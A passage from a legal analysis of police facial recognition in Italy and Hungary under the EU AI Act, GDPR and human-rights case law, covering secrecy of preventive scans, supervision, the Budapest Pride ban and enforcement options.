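Article 9 of the decree requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, records of the system's operation and notification of each use. The data protection authority supervises high-risk AI in policing, and the August changes specified its powers. It is a good choice of supervisor, since it has already stopped two facial recognition systems and has publicly criticised this law. In Italy, both notices of a scan are therefore likely to go to the same authority.

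The draft does less for the person affected. It applies a rule from the Italian law on preventive wiretaps to preventive scans. Under this rule, the police may use what they learn to guide an investigation but not as evidence in court, which protects suspects from being convicted on a match that no judge approved. But the wiretap rule also forbids anyone to mention the preventive measure in the investigation file or in testimony. If that part applies to face scans, a man could be arrested, tried and convicted without learning that the police had found him through a station camera.

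Such secrecy would be hard to reconcile with the duty to inform people set out in *Landeck*. Italy could instead copy the German rules on notifying people after covert measures.

The submission to the lower house also proposed an annual report to parliament on how often the police use these systems and how this affects people's rights. That would be a modest addition to the totals the Commission has to publish. It could reveal problems that no single file would show, for example that prosecutors had extended most authorisations several times.

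Deleting a photograph does not remove what an AI model learned from it. This matters because police forces may work with universities and companies to develop AI systems. The draft already covers much of this risk, since it keeps sensitive operational data away from these partners and bars them from using models that the police trained on it. Another expert submission to the Camera dei deputati (2026) recommended a ban on building biometric data into models meant for other uses, with wording that also names the components of a model, such as its weights.

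### Hungary and the banned march

The Hungarian law of March 2025, which banned events such as Pride marches in the name of child protection, fails for a different reason. The main objection is to its aim rather than its foreseeability. However well or badly it was drafted, anyone who read it could see that going to a banned march might lead to a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about 500 euros, and that the police might use facial recognition to enforce it.

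None of the AI Act's exceptions covers attending a march, so Hungarian police may not scan a crowd live to find people who break the ban, even with a judge's approval. The police could try to stay outside Article 5 by photographing marchers and comparing the pictures later, but on the Commission's reading of "real-time", they would have to wait until the marchers had probably left. A march lasts for hours, so an officer who sends in a photograph and gets a name back while people are still walking would be using live identification.

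Hungary could also argue that attending a march is a minor offence rather than a crime, so the ban on live scanning for law enforcement does not apply. This argument is difficult to make after *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (2021), a case about Latvian drivers' penalty points. The CJEU held that whether an offence is criminal under the Law Enforcement Directive depends on the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as on how national law classifies it. Even if the argument succeeded, the police would still need an exception under the GDPR.

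After *Glukhin*, delayed comparison would not make the law compatible with the Convention either. Hungary's case may be weaker than Russia's, because the ban itself is legally doubtful. In *Alekseyev v. Russia* (2010), the ECtHR held that Moscow had violated the Convention by repeatedly banning Pride events. A state can hardly show a pressing social need to identify people for attending an event that it should have allowed. A match would also suggest something about a marcher's political opinions and perhaps their sexual orientation, which are kinds of information that Article 10 of the Directive protects most strictly.

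Budapest Pride went ahead on 28 June 2025 despite the police ban and drew a very large crowd. The next month, the police announced that they would not fine the people who had attended, but this came too late for anyone who had stayed home because of the cameras.

Hungary already had the cameras and the facial database, so parliament needed only one vote to extend the list of offences for which the police could use them. TechRadar's *The end of anonymous protest* warns that such expansion may follow naturally once facial recognition becomes normal. Italy's decree could be amended in the same way, although the AI Act would stop the Italian parliament from adding minor offences to the live scans. The Act has no list of offences for searches of recorded footage. An Italian government that wanted to identify peaceful protesters would therefore find Article 10 of the decree more useful than Article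 8.

### What the Commission and the courts can do

The Commission's July warning had no legal force. To compel a change, the Commission would have to open an infringement procedure, which begins with a formal letter and can end before the CJEU. It has good reason to start with the Italian decree's exceptions to deletion, because it can assess them from the legal text, without secret police files. It would have a strong case against Hungary if the police used the cameras live, but it would need evidence of how quickly they compare the pictures.

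Italian judges can act sooner. If a case depended on a prosecutor's authorisation, the court could ask the CJEU whether that prosecutor was independent enough. A challenge under the Italian constitution is also possible. The submission to the lower house questioned whether parliament's delegation to the government was constitutional, and the Constitutional Court can strike down a decree that goes beyond its enabling law.

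Either route requires a case, which is unlikely because preventive scans are secret. The data protection authority does not have to wait for a complaint. It could start with the first authorisations under Article 8 and check whether the prosecutor had asked why the person sought was expected in that place. It could also check what happened to the images after the 15 days.
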